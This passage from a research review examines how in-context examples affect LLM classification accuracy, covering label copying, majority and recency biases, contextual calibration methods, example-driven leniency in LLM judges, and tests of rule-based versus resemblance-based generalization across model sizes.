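The largest gains were on a clinical task. Aphasia is a loss of language ability, often after a stroke. Clinicians assess it partly by counting "correct information units", the words in a patient's speech that are intelligible, accurate and relevant. *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?* (2026) tested whether models could identify these words. With several examples, F1 rose from 0.385 to 0.782 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.549 to 0.776 for Mistral-7B and from 0.620 to 0.817 for Llama-3.1-8B. All three gains were statistically significant.

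A fixed set of examples worked as well as examples chosen separately for each part of the transcript, so the gain didn't depend on finding a closely matching example whose labels the model could repeat. The result suggests that these fairly small models can use examples to apply an unfamiliar criterion, but it doesn't show that one example would have been enough.

*AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) used models to sort people's written reasons for taking part in a German survey into categories such as fun, helping science and anonymity. It compared a simple prompt, a prompt with descriptions of the categories and a prompt with examples. The prompt with examples worked best overall, raising macro F1 by 0.18 over the simple prompt in both open models. A GPT model scored about 0.71 with examples and 0.87 after further training on labelled answers (fine-tuning).

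For some models, however, descriptions worked better than examples for the anonymity and recruitment categories and for the leftover category of answers that fit nowhere else. A leftover category is hard to illustrate because its members may have nothing in common, and a few examples could make it look narrower than it is.

### Why some tasks gain and others lose

The familiarity of the labels could explain the gain on aphasic speech and the losses in argument classification, but not why one example helped with sentiment in the AutoAnnotator tests. A model is unlikely to know exactly which words count as correct information units, whereas "for" and "against" are ordinary words, and sentiment is just as familiar.

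The score without examples is a better guide, but still far from reliable. Many of the largest gains were in models that started with low scores. In *Do language families matter?*, a study of sentiment analysis across languages, Mistral did comparatively badly without examples and improved greatly with a few, while GPT-4o got slightly worse in Arabic, Portuguese and Spanish. But low scores have more room to rise, and a score that is low partly by chance will tend to rise on a second test whatever the prompt contains.

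There are also exceptions in both directions. In *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B's F1 rose from an already high 87.5% without examples to 91.8% with the best number of examples, though picking the best of several scores exaggerates the gain somewhat. In the argument study, Llama 3.1 8B started much lower, at 72.0%, yet lost 10 points.

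The completeness of the instructions probably matters too. Bezerra and Amancio (2026), in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, studied how models classify the reason why one scientific paper cites another, such as to give background or to use a method. They tested gpt-oss-20b on two datasets, ACL-ARC with six classes and SciCite with three. The prompt defined every label. With the citation sentence as the only input, macro F1 hardly changed as they added examples:

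| Dataset | 0 examples | 1 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL-ARC | 0.617 | 0.601 | 0.585 | 0.600 |
| SciCite | 0.736 | 0.728 | 0.758 | not tested |

None of the answers was invalid, so a change in format can't have masked a change in judgement. But each definition came with an illustrative sentence, so even the "zero-shot" prompt contained one example for every label, and the comparison didn't test the effect of a first example on its own. It shows that further examples added little to a prompt that already explained and illustrated each class.

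Adding the definitions to a prompt with three examples raised gpt-oss-20b's score on SciCite from 0.663 to 0.758, so the definitions provided something that the examples had not. *Much Ado about Prompting* similarly found that examples and category descriptions can partly replace each other.

Bezerra and Amancio also tried removing the citation sentence and giving the model only the names of the papers' authors. On SciCite, one example then lowered macro F1 from 0.345 to 0.254, and three examples, one per class, brought it back to 0.325. Label copying could produce this pattern, since a model with so little information might fall back on the only label it has seen. On ACL-ARC, however, one example slightly raised the score, from 0.145 to 0.171. The SciCite pattern is worth following up, but it doesn't prove copying.

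Studies found both gains and losses, whether they used one example or several. The aphasia study found large gains with several examples, while the argument study mostly found losses with three. With one example, performance improved in the biomedical and AutoAnnotator tests, and results were mixed in the legal and Maltese tests. The tasks also differed in their models, labels and instructions, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

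### Evidence that small models relied on the examples

None of these studies both compares one example with none across many instruction-tuned models and traces the smaller models' losses to copying. The closest is *Can open source large language models be used for tumor documentation* (Lenz, Ustjanzew and colleagues, 2025), which tested eleven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on German doctors' notes. It used several examples instead of one, but it also changed the subject of the examples, which tests for content copying more directly than measuring a drop in the score.

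The notes came from a urology department, and all the patients were men with prostate cancer, some of whom also had other tumours. One set of examples came from urology, and the other came from an invented gynaecology unit and mentioned breast and ovarian cancer, which didn't occur in the notes. A model that learned only disease names from the examples should have gained nothing from the second set.

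In the first task, the model had to find any confirmed tumour diagnosis in each of 149 extracts, leaving out tumours that doctors only suspected or had ruled out. Lenz and colleagues used two, four or six examples, half with a diagnosis and half without. Most models improved, even with the gynaecology examples. This is good evidence of rule use, because the models must have learned something that carried over to other diseases, such as the difference between a suspected diagnosis and a confirmed one.

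Unlike the larger models, the three smallest, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, missed more of the real diagnoses as the number of examples grew. The examples contained equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so the models were not simply copying a majority label. Lenz and colleagues think the examples made it harder for the models to distinguish what counts as a tumour diagnosis.

The second task was to give each diagnosis its code from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. Almost all the models did best without examples, probably because they had already learned the codes. Llama 3.2 1B and EuroLLM 1.7B did badly when the examples came from gynaecology, and Lenz and colleagues concluded that these two models hadn't learned the codes and relied entirely on the examples.

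This is still an inference from the scores, not from a count of answers that repeated a code from the examples. But changing the subject of the examples gives much stronger evidence for it than one low score would. The change also shows how well-matched examples can hide copying. Prostate cancer appears in 103 of the 149 extracts, so a model that copied the prostate cancer code from a urology example would often be right even if it could not produce any correct codes on its own.

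Performance didn't improve steadily with model size in these results, though. Llama 3.2 3B came close to Mistral 7B at finding diagnoses, and the 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the best models with 7 to 12 billion. When the smallest models lacked the necessary knowledge, they relied on the examples, but this doesn't establish that small models tend to copy in general.

The evidence for copying is weaker in other studies. *Do language families matter?* suggests that GPT-4o, a large model, did worse in some languages possibly because it fitted its answers too closely to patterns in the examples, such as short and simple wording. In the Turkish study by Karakaş and Şimşek, Llama 3.1 8B called too many sentences idiomatic, while Qwen 2.5 called too few idiomatic. Both models saw one example per class, so the difference must come at least partly from the models themselves.

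### Format, judgement and chance

A change in the overall score can have several causes. In the tumour study, the models gave unusable answers much more often when the prompt had no examples, and Lenz and colleagues counted those answers as wrong when they calculated accuracy. Part of the gain in accuracy therefore came from better formatting. They also measured how often the models correctly reported no tumour, leaving out the unusable answers. That score rose in almost all cases too, so the examples improved the models' judgement as well as their formatting.

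Examples can also make models less reliable at following the answer format. In *Benchmarking large language models for pathogen–disease classification in post-acute infection syndromes*, adding three examples lowered the scores of most general-purpose models. Qwen2.5-72B's rate of invalid answers rose sharply, to 10.8%. Llama 3.1 70B gave no invalid answers but said yes far too often, finding 98% of the true links between pathogens and diseases but correctly rejecting only 34% of the false ones. A better parser might recover some of Qwen's answers, but it wouldn't help with Llama's because they were already valid.

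Examples sometimes mainly move errors from one class to another. *AI-assisted tumor board decision-making in pancreatic oncology* tested whether a model could match a specialist panel's treatment decisions. Without examples, the model identified all 12 patients the panel had sent for surgery but only one of the seven who were to have other treatment first. With examples, it identified all seven, but 80% of the patients it assigned to that group belonged elsewhere, and it missed three quarters of the surgery patients.

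This reversal comes from a very small sample. The published rates for the prompt with examples are consistent with a test on 30 patients, only three of whom were due to have other treatment before surgery. The other 12 of the original 42 patients were presumably used as examples. The model could have produced this pattern by copying a label or by misinterpreting the category, and three patients are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

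Few of the studies test whether their differences are statistically significant, and those that do sometimes find that they are not. *Automated RECIST tumor response classification through prompt-guided large language models* used a model to judge from clinical texts whether tumours were shrinking or growing. The model's F1 fell from 0.716 without examples to 0.652 with two per class, then recovered as more examples were added. The paper found no significant difference between no examples and five per class, and suggests the earlier dip came from noise or from overfitting to a few examples.

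Even a significant result usually applies to only one choice of examples, and experiments show that another choice can give a very different score.

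## Experiments that change the example's label

The most direct test for label copying is to change the example's label, but few experiments have done this with a single example. Most of the evidence comes from prompts with four or eight examples, and the original explanation comes from a study of GPT-3.

### Label repetition in GPT-3

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) proposed the label-copying explanation, that a single example can lower accuracy because the model often repeats that example's label. They tested the early GPT-3 base models on six classification datasets and averaged each score over five random draws of examples. On DBpedia, a dataset with 14 equally common topics, the 2.7-billion-parameter model's mean accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. They found similar drops on other datasets.

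Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the model did this. Their published measurements come from prompts with four examples. In one test, they put four film reviews labelled positive or negative in the prompt and varied the number and order of the positive ones. The model gave a label more often when it was the more common one in the prompt, which is majority-label bias. It also favoured labels near the end of the prompt, which they called recency bias. Recency could outweigh frequency. After three positive reviews and then one negative review, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although only half were.

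With a single example, both biases favour the same answer, because the example's label is the most common and the most recent. One example could therefore plausibly bias a model like this strongly, though the study didn't report the rate.

The 2.7-billion-parameter model lost accuracy on four of the six datasets, but the 175-billion-parameter version improved on all six, rising from 22.0% to 79.3% on DBpedia. This fits the claim that small models copy more than large ones, but two sizes of one old base model are weak evidence.

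### How much accuracy copying costs

Suppose a model copies the example's label with probability c and otherwise answers correctly with probability a. If there are K equally common classes, a copied label is right one time in K, so:

accuracy = (1 − c)a + c/K

A model that is right 85% of the time on a four-class task would fall to 73% accuracy if it copied the example's label on one input in five (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2/4 = 0.73).

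The loss can also be written as c(a − 1/K). A model that classifies well therefore loses more than a weak one that copies equally often, and a model that was only guessing loses nothing. This could partly explain why the two largest losses in Dwivedi and Soni's news test were in models with high zero-shot scores.

The formula also gives a rough copying rate for GPT-3 on DBpedia. If the example changed nothing else, a drop in accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9% with 14 classes means the model copied the label on about 35% of inputs. If the example also taught the model something useful, the true rate was higher.

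Copying also affects some classes more than others. In the four-class case above, the model would correctly classify 88% of the inputs in the example's class but only 68% of those in the other three.

When some classes are more common than others, the c/K term becomes c times the share of inputs that belong to the example's class. Suppose 10% of messages are urgent and the model is right 85% of the time without copying. With c = 0.2, an example labelled "urgent" lowers accuracy to 70%. One labelled "not urgent" raises it to 86%, so copying a common label can look like a small improvement.

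The formula assumes that the model is equally likely to copy the example's label on any input. In practice, a bias towards one label mostly changes answers where the model was nearly undecided, which makes it possible to correct some of the errors afterwards.

### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues found that the biases usually shifted all of the model's scores towards one label. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 would have been 94% accurate if it had answered "positive" only when it gave that label a probability above 68%, instead of the usual 50%. Their correction, contextual calibration, estimates such a cut-off without any further labelled data:

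1. After the examples, insert an input with no content, such as "N/A", and record the probability that the model gives each label.
2. For each real input, divide the probability of each label by the one recorded for "N/A".
3. Choose the label with the highest result.

For instance, after one negative and one positive film review, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, though an unbiased model would give 50%. Suppose it then gives a real review 58% for positive and 42% for negative. Dividing these by the probabilities for "N/A" gives 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the answer changes to negative. Zhao and colleagues averaged the results from three empty or meaningless inputs. The method needs the label probabilities, so someone who sees only the model's written answer can't use it directly.

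These are the mean accuracies of the 2.7-billion-parameter model, in percent:

| Dataset | No example | One example | No example, calibrated | One example, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 44.7 | 33.0 | 63.2 | 59.6 |
| TREC (question types) | 31.0 | 24.3 | 38.8 | 36.8 |
| CB (inference between texts) | 44.6 | 33.8 | 50.0 | 33.0 |
| RTE (inference between texts) | 44.8 | 49.6 | 49.5 | 50.4 |
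| SST-2 (film reviews) | 57.2 | 67.3 | 71.4 | 79.1 |
| DBpedia (topics) | 36.0 | 25.9 | 38.7 | 61.6 |

The DBpedia result is the best evidence for the label-copying explanation. Calibration only rescales the labels' probabilities, so it can't add knowledge about the topics. Yet the calibrated model did far better with the example than without it. The example must have helped the model distinguish the topics, but a bias in its answers hid the improvement before calibration.

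The other datasets support the explanation less well. Zhao and colleagues write that calibration removed the drop in three cases out of four, but this is true only if the calibrated one-shot score is compared with the uncalibrated zero-shot score. When both scores are calibrated, one example still lowers accuracy on AG News, TREC and CB. The loss shrinks from about 12 points to 4 on AG News and from 7 to 2 on TREC, but on CB it grows from 11 to 17. (The paper's text also lists SST-2 as the fourth drop, whereas its results show a gain there and a loss on CB.)

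A gain from calibration is not enough to show that a model was copying, because calibration corrects any general preference for a label, whatever the source. It raised accuracy on AG News by 18.5 points even when the prompt contained no example to copy. Without examples, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on DBpedia, and Zhao and colleagues found that it tended to prefer label names that are common words.

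Calibration also helped the 175-billion-parameter model, although a single example hadn't lowered its accuracy. Its one-shot accuracy rose from 62.1% to 77.1% on AG News and from 57.7% to 75.7% on TREC, and changed by six points or less on the other four datasets.

### Calibration in instruction-tuned models

Contextual calibration works less well in models that have learned to follow instructions. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, tested text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, on three sets of tweets with eight examples in the prompt. With a written instruction in the prompt, calibration lowered the model's average macro F1 from 64.1 to 56.7 (on a scale of 0 to 100).

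Part of the problem is that "N/A" isn't neutral. Fei and colleagues found that calibrating with it made GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, favour the positive class in sentiment analysis. Calibrating with "N/A" also misses biases that come from the subject matter. GPT-J showed no preference between "hate" and "neutral" on random English words, but when the random words came from a hate-speech dataset, it gave "hate" a probability of 95%. Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias. It comes from the words of the new input rather than from the example, though it can look like label copying in the overall results.

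They therefore replaced "N/A" with average-length strings of random words from the texts to be classified, and averaged over 20 such strings. This version, domain-context calibration, raised text-davinci-002's score from 64.1 to 68.1 with the instruction and from 58.5 to 71.9 without it.

In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) ran a much larger test, with 279 tasks and ten models of 7 to 40 billion parameters, half of them instruction-tuned. Every prompt included an instruction. Contextual calibration gave little or no gain and often made the instruction-tuned models worse. The random-word version helped when the prompt had few or no examples, but it mostly failed in instruction-tuned models given eight or more examples. Reif and Schwartz suggest that these models rarely see meaningless inputs during training, so their reaction to such inputs may be a poor guide to how they treat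 real ones.

The paper's own method estimates the bias from the examples instead. It removes one example from the prompt, has the model classify it using the rest, and repeats this for every example. With 8 or 16 examples, this clearly improved instruction-tuned models and outperformed the other two calibration methods. It can't correct the effect of a single example, because removing that example leaves a zero-shot prompt, which measures the model's prior but not what the example added to it.

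*Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) argues that rescaling the labels, as all these methods do, isn't enough when a model's predictions are badly misoriented. For example, if a model tends to give negative reviews higher scores for "positive" than it gives positive reviews, no cut-off will make it accurate.

### Uneven labels in newer models

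Reif and Schwartz also varied the balance of labels directly, using eight-example prompts on 197 two-class tasks. In both base and instruction-tuned models, bias and accuracy changed little until at least seven of the eight examples had the same label. The instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to imbalance. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of language models, reports a test with four film reviews in the prompt. Majority-label bias was likewise weaker in larger and instruction-tuned models.

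These results suggest that a moderate imbalance between labels does little harm in recent models. A prompt with a single example is always completely unbalanced, because it shows only one label. But one example is much weaker evidence than eight that every answer should be the same, so results for eight identical labels probably overstate the effect of one.

When all eight examples have the same label, instruction-tuned models respond differently depending on the model and the prompt format. Liu found that base models almost always repeated the label, and also tested two instruction-tuned models on inputs from the other class. With plain text prompts, these two models scored 52 to 87 percentage points lower than with balanced labels. In the usual chat format, the gap shrank to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better with identical labels than with balanced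 ones. Anyone testing chat models without their chat format could therefore greatly overestimate how much they copy the label.

Contextual calibration didn't solve the problem in Liu's tests, leaving a 40-point gap on a task with animal descriptions. Liu instead recommends ending the prompt with a correctly labelled example from another class. When the last of the eight examples came from the other class, accuracy on that class rose from 0% to 100%, but putting the same example first had no effect. The 100% score covers only inputs from the last example's class, so a model that simply copied the last label would also get 100%.

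Vision-language models, which accept images and text, also show majority-label bias. *BiasICL* (2025) kept the number of medical images in the prompt constant and raised the share with a positive diagnosis. The models diagnosed skin cancer or a collapsed lung more often in new images as that share rose, and the increase was mostly close to linear.

### Changing the label of a single example

Dikaios and colleagues varied the label of a single example in the prompt given to five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to decide whether one text follows from another (entailment). The QNLI and SciTail datasets have two possible answers, while MNLI has three: entailment, contradiction and neutral. The researchers repeated each test with ten draws of examples and used a scoring method that rules out parse failures.

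An entailment example gave the best one-shot score in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Its advantage over at least one other label was statistically significant in six of these, not counting Phi-4-mini on MNLI. Mistral 7B was the only model for which the example's label had no significant effect on any dataset.

Whether a single example helped or hurt Llama 3.1 8B could depend on its label. On QNLI, the model's macro F1 rose from 0.771 with no examples to 0.822 with one example labelled "entailment". Every other prompt with examples, including one with a single "not entailment" example, scored lower than the prompt with no examples. On all three datasets, the model scored higher with one "entailment" example than with any other prompt, including those with up to 15 examples.

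Dikaios and colleagues also measured the total variation distance between the mix of the model's answers and the true mix of classes. This is the share of answers that would have to change class for the totals to match. On MNLI, it was 0.260 for Llama 3.2 3B without an example, 0.278 with an entailment example and 0.607 with a neutral one. The three classes are equally common, so a distance of 0.607 means about 94% of the model's answers fell in one class.

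If that class was "neutral", this is label copying on a large scale. But the paper breaks down the answers by class only for entailment examples, and the distance alone doesn't show which class the model favoured.

Other results don't fit simple copying. SciTail has two classes, so copying one label should push the answers the opposite way from copying the other. Yet the distance between Phi-4-mini's mix of answers and the true mix fell from 0.361 without an example to 0.183 with an "entails" example and 0.313 with a "neutral" one. Gemma 2 9B also moved closer to the true mix with either label. Unless one of the labels pushed the answers past the true mix, something else about the prompt must have helped, possibly its different wording.

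Phi-4-mini also put nearly all its MNLI answers in one class when the prompt contained one example, and it still did badly with up to five examples. The three-example prompts had one example from each class, so the model wasn't just copying the most common label in the prompt. Its F1 was 0.508 with no examples and 0.806 with 15.

Dikaios and colleagues suggest that entailment examples carry more useful information than examples with other labels. Alternatively, the models may have predicted "entailment" too rarely without an example, and an entailment example corrected this bias by pushing them towards that label. If so, the best label for an example would depend on the model's prior and could differ on another task.

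### Five different examples for one judge

Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, measured how much results vary depending on which single example is used. One model answered questions about short videos, and another, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the answers. The judge classified each answer as Yes if it matched a reference answer or No if it didn't. The example in the judge's prompt showed a question, the reference answer, an answer to judge and the verdict.

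The study reports "accuracy", but this is the percentage of answers that the judge accepted. A more lenient judge therefore produces a higher score, even if the answers are no better. These are the results for five different examples on two sets of questions, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, with four frames from each video:

| Example in the prompt | Its verdict | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.1 | 77.7 |
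| Example 1 | not reported | 71.2 | 73.1 |
| Example 2 | No | 58.7 | 77.0 |
| Example 3 | Yes | 58.4 | 78.7 |
| Example 4 | No | 53.1 | 65.0 |
| Example 5 | Yes | 63.6 | 78.1 |
| Average of the five | – | 61.0 | 74.4 |

On NExT-QA, scores span 18 points across the five examples. Testing only the first example would show a gain of 16.1 points over the zero-shot prompt, but the average gain over all five is 5.9 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.126). The true average effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 14. On MSVD-QA, adding one example lowered the score by an average of 3.4 points.

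Ahmad and colleagues recommend averaging over at least four draws, but four would still leave a standard error of about 3.4 points on NExT-QA. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 12. Most of the one-shot results in the benchmark and annotation studies come from a single draw, so many of their smaller gains and losses could reverse with a different example.

The verdict in the example may explain part of the variation. The average score was higher after a Yes example than after a No example, by 5.1 points on NExT-QA and 7.4 on MSVD-QA. Label copying would produce a difference in this direction, but the evidence is weak because there were only two examples of each kind. On NExT-QA, one of the Yes examples led to a slightly lower score than one of the No examples. The first example, which this comparison leaves out, led to the highest score of all.

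The model that answered the questions also saw the example, which is a further confound. Ahmad and colleagues think that examples with longer answers led the model to write longer answers. That would help on NExT-QA, where the reference answers are often phrases, and hurt on MSVD-QA, where they are mostly single words. But Ahmad and colleagues also report that on a sample of 200 questions from each dataset, the model gave the same answers whatever the prompt. If the examples had no effect on these 400 answers, they probably had little effect on the rest.

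On those samples, the researchers also tested the judge with four examples and compared its decisions with human ones. People accepted 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers. The judge accepted 55% to 58% when one or two of the four example verdicts were Yes, but 86% when three were. On MSVD-QA, people accepted 63.5% of the answers, and the same change raised the judge's acceptance rate from 61.5–66% to 83%. Most of the extra acceptances were mistakes. With three Yes verdicts, the judge wrongly accepted 66 NExT-QA answers and wrongly rejected 7.

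The answers were the same each time, so the change must have come from the judge's examples, but not necessarily from their labels. The only set with three Yes verdicts also had a different mix of question types. Ahmad and colleagues reasonably argue that question type matters too little to explain such a large jump, but a set with three Yes verdicts and the usual mix would have settled the point.

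They also suggest that the judge already leaned towards Yes, so extra Yes examples pushed it further while extra No examples had little effect. Their figures don't clearly support this, because with two Yes and two No examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of four cases.

The four-example prompts, apart from the set with three Yes verdicts, gave much steadier results than the one-example prompts, with scores within about 4 points of each other on NExT-QA. But more examples don't always remove the variation. Reif and Schwartz tested the base version of Llama 2 7B with five different sets of eight examples per task. Its average F1 was 0.565 with the best set for each task and 0.355 with the worst. The sets that gave low scores also tended to make the model much more accurate on some classes than on others.

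### One example from each class

When the prompt includes one example from each class, no label is in the majority, but the models can still be strongly biased. The Turkish study by Karakaş and Şimşek shows this well because it includes a zero-shot baseline. Of its 147 test sentences, 49 contained a verb used idiomatically and 98 did not.

| Model | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, one per class | Called idiomatic, no examples | Called idiomatic, one per class |
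|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.6% | 54.4% | 2% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 63.3% | 81.6% | 12% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 66.7% | 82.3% | 4% | 40% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published error counts, and the correct figure would be 33%. With examples, Llama and Qwen had opposite biases, but Qwen was already biased without them, and the examples reduced its bias. The examples made all three models answer "idiomatic" more often, but the increase was too small in Qwen, slightly too large in GPT-OSS and far too large in Llama.

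Neither majority-label bias nor recency bias easily explains this. The two labels were equally common, and the literal example comes last in the published prompt, so recency bias should have favoured "literal". Recency bias can be strong in base models. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the order of one positive and one negative review, GPT-3's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 51.3%. Karakaş and Şimşek didn't test the reverse order, so the effect of order in their prompt is unknown.

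Llama's 10-point loss in accuracy is also a misleading measure of what the examples did. Without them, the model found none of the 49 idiomatic sentences, and its accuracy was slightly below the 66.7% it would have got by calling every sentence literal. With them, it found 43 but wrongly called 61 literal sentences idiomatic. Its macro F1, calculated from these counts, rose from 0.39 to 0.54.

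## Experiments that set the rule against the example

Changing an example's label shows whether a model's answers change with it, but not whether the model is also applying a rule. Some researchers therefore build prompts in which the rule and the most similar example lead to different answers, so each answer shows which one the model followed. In recent tests of this kind, larger models copied the example's label less often in some model families, but size was a poor predictor of copying across families.

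### Rules and resemblance

There are two ways to classify a new item from a set of examples. Rule-based generalization uses only the few features that determine the class. Exemplar-based generalization compares the new item with each example on all features and classifies it by overall resemblance.

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, tested whether a model follows a rule or goes by resemblance to the examples. Suppose a prompt labels a red circle "dax", a red square "dax" and a blue square "fep", then asks about a blue circle. Colour alone explains all three labels, so a model that follows the rule should answer "fep". The blue circle shares its shape with the red circle and its colour with the blue square, so a model that goes by resemblance should answer "dax" and "fep" about equally often.

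Chan and colleagues first trained small networks from scratch on artificial data. These networks classified entirely by resemblance when the examples were in the prompt, but entirely by the rule when they had learned the same kind of examples in training. Among three base models trained on ordinary text, the 70-billion-parameter model partly used the rule, the 7-billion-parameter model used it less, and the 1-billion-parameter model classified almost purely by resemblance.

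This supports the claim that small models copy and large ones learn the rule, but the evidence comes from three base models from 2022. Training also mattered, since the small networks came to use rules when they were trained on sequences that required one, but not when they were made larger.

### A test with made-up words

The most detailed recent test is from October 2026. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave models small invented languages, in which words such as "big" and "many" each add an ending to a noun. A shortened prompt looks like this:

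| Line in the prompt | What it shows |
|---|---|
| small dap = dap-il | "small" adds -il |
| big trum = trum-or | "big" adds -or |
| one fen = fen-um | "one" adds -um |
| many pab = pab-nak | "many" adds -nak |
| small one gib = gib-il-um | a combination |
| small many vok = vok-il-nak | a combination |
| big one zud = zud-or-um | the closest example to the question |
| big many wug = | the question |

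The correct answer under the rule is "wug-or-nak", because "big" adds -or and "many" adds -nak. A model that copies the endings of the closest example answers "wug-or-um". Every prompt has new nouns, new endings and a new missing combination, so a model can't have memorized the answer.

Yang and colleagues measured copying by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to these two answers:

P(copy) = p(copied) / (p(copied) + p(correct))

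If a model gives "wug-or-um" a probability of 3% and "wug-or-nak" 1%, P(copy) is 0.75. A value of 0.5 means that the two are equally likely. These are the results for 17 models:

| Family | P(copy), from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 410M: 0.91; 1.4B: 0.75; 2.8B: 0.73; 6.9B: 0.83; 12B: 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 0.86; 1.5B: 0.49; 3B: 0.10; 7B: 0.02 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 0.50; 1.7B: 0.09; 4B: 0.01; 8B: 0.00 |
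| OLMo-2 | 1B: 0.58; 7B: 0.21; 13B: 0.16 |
| Gemma-3 | 4B: 0.09 |

Six models clearly favoured the copied answer (0.70 or more), eight clearly favoured the correct one (0.30 or less), and three fell in between.

P(copy) excludes every other answer, which matters most for the weaker models. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote its own answer, it produced the copied form on only 7% of prompts and added just one ending on 75%. Pythia-12B copied more often, producing the copied form on 47% of prompts and the correct one on 3%. A high P(copy) can therefore mean that a model can't build the correct form, rather than that it tends strongly to repeat the example. The same problem affects some models that favour the correct form. Qwen3-1.7B wrote it on only 43% of prompts, while Qwen3-8B did so on 93%.

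### Which words control the answer

Yang and colleagues also tested which words in the prompt the answer depended on. A language model draws on earlier words through a process called attention as it produces the next one. The researchers blocked attention from the answer to particular words, while leaving those words in the prompt, and measured how the odds of the correct form over the copied one changed.

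Pythia-2.8B originally favoured the copied form by about 8 to 1 (these odds are geometric averages over prompts). Blocking its access to the ending -um in the closest example made it favour the correct form by about 13 to 1. Qwen3-8B originally favoured the correct form by more than 7,000 to 1, but blocking the word "many" in the question made it favour the copied form by more than 4 to 1. Blocking unrelated lines made little difference. The Pythia figures are somewhat exaggerated because this version of the test used low-precision arithmetic, but a more precise run gave shifts in the same direction.

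Deleting the closest example made Pythia-2.8B favour the correct form but hardly affected Qwen3-8B, which had not been relying on that example.

A model that favours the correct form may still be unable to write it. In another test, the researchers replaced a model's internal representation of the requested word with one from a prompt that asked for something else, such as "one" instead of "many". Pythia models switched to the newly requested combination in 59–69% of cases when the prompt already showed it, but in at most 8% when it didn't. Qwen3-8B switched in 91% of cases even when the prompt didn't show the combination. The Pythia models had encoded the request, but they could rarely produce a combination that wasn't in the prompt.

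### How rule use develops in training

The developers of OLMo-2-7B published copies of the model saved throughout its training, so Yang and colleagues could see when each ability appeared. The times are in tokens of training text:

| Ability | When it appeared |
|---|---|
| Repeats the new noun on more than 85% of prompts | 11 billion |
| Gives the right ending for words like "big" at least 70% of the time | 76 billion |
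| Writes combinations shown in the prompt at least half the time | 224 billion |
| Gives the right ending for words like "many" at least 70% of the time | 338 billion |
| Depends more on the requested word than on the closest example | 336–630 billion |
| Picks the missing form from four choices more often than chance | about 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the missing form on at least 15% of prompts | about 3.6 trillion |

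The closest example stopped determining the model's answer about a trillion training tokens before accuracy rose above chance, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the change during that period.

The order was similar but less consistent in other models. The researchers followed 17 training runs, seven of which ended with accuracy above chance. In all seven, the requested word first outweighed the closest example by the time accuracy was first seen to pass chance. This change reversed for a time in OLMo-2-13B, and in an older OLMo model the balance shifted back and forth until after accuracy had started to rise. The order also broke down when the researchers trained Pythia-1.4B directly on the task, because both changes happened almost at once.

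### Training that changes copying

Yang and colleagues then trained small models further to see what would reduce copying. Three methods had very different results:

- **Reading definitions.** They trained SmolLM2-1.7B on real passages that define a term and then use it. After a billion tokens, P(copy) was still about 0.84, and the model wrote the missing form on about 1% of prompts.
- **Suppressing copying.** In the smaller SmolLM2-360M, they penalized attention to the closest example's ending in the ten components that did most to favour the copied form. That attention almost disappeared, but P(copy) stayed slightly above 0.5 and the model never wrote the missing form.
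- **Practising the task.** They replaced 3% of the training text with artificial documents that define endings and then ask for combinations. P(copy) in SmolLM2-1.7B fell from 0.82 to 0.006, and the model wrote the missing form on 99% of prompts.

So practice taught the model the rule, while stopping it from copying did not. The gain was narrow, and scores on five other tests each changed by no more than 3 percentage points. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the labels in ordinary classification tasks, the practised model followed the new meanings slightly less well than before, by 3.2 points on film reviews and 1.5 on AG News.

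A different kind of practice did help with classification. The researchers had a language model turn real documents into exercises that each define a label, term or rule and ask a question that can only be answered from the definition. On classification tasks with made-up class names, training SmolLM2-1.7B on these exercises instead of the original documents raised accuracy by 17.6 points on question types, 17.2 on DBpedia topics and 3.7 on questions from Yahoo. Performance on the made-up-word test did not change.

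These results are a reason not to use P(copy) to predict how a model will classify messages. The ability to follow rules for word endings improved separately from the ability to follow rules for labels, even in the same model. The made-up-word prompts also contain many examples rather than one, and no sentence stating the rule. They measure something closer to content copying than to label copying, because the ending the model reuses depends on the example's resemblance to the question.

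### Does size predict copying?

In the made-up-word test, P(copy) fell with every increase in model size within the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and OLMo-2 families. Pythia showed no such trend after its smallest model. A larger model can also copy more than a smaller one from another family. Pythia-12B mostly favoured the copied answer, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-4B favoured the correct one.

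The amount of training could explain part of this. Pythia-12B was trained on 300 billion tokens, and OLMo-2-7B still relied on the closest example after that many, so a Pythia model trained for longer might have changed too. But more training isn't always enough. OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token, did not switch in 5 trillion tokens, while the 7-billion-parameter Comma switched after about 545 billion. The data and model design presumably matter as well.

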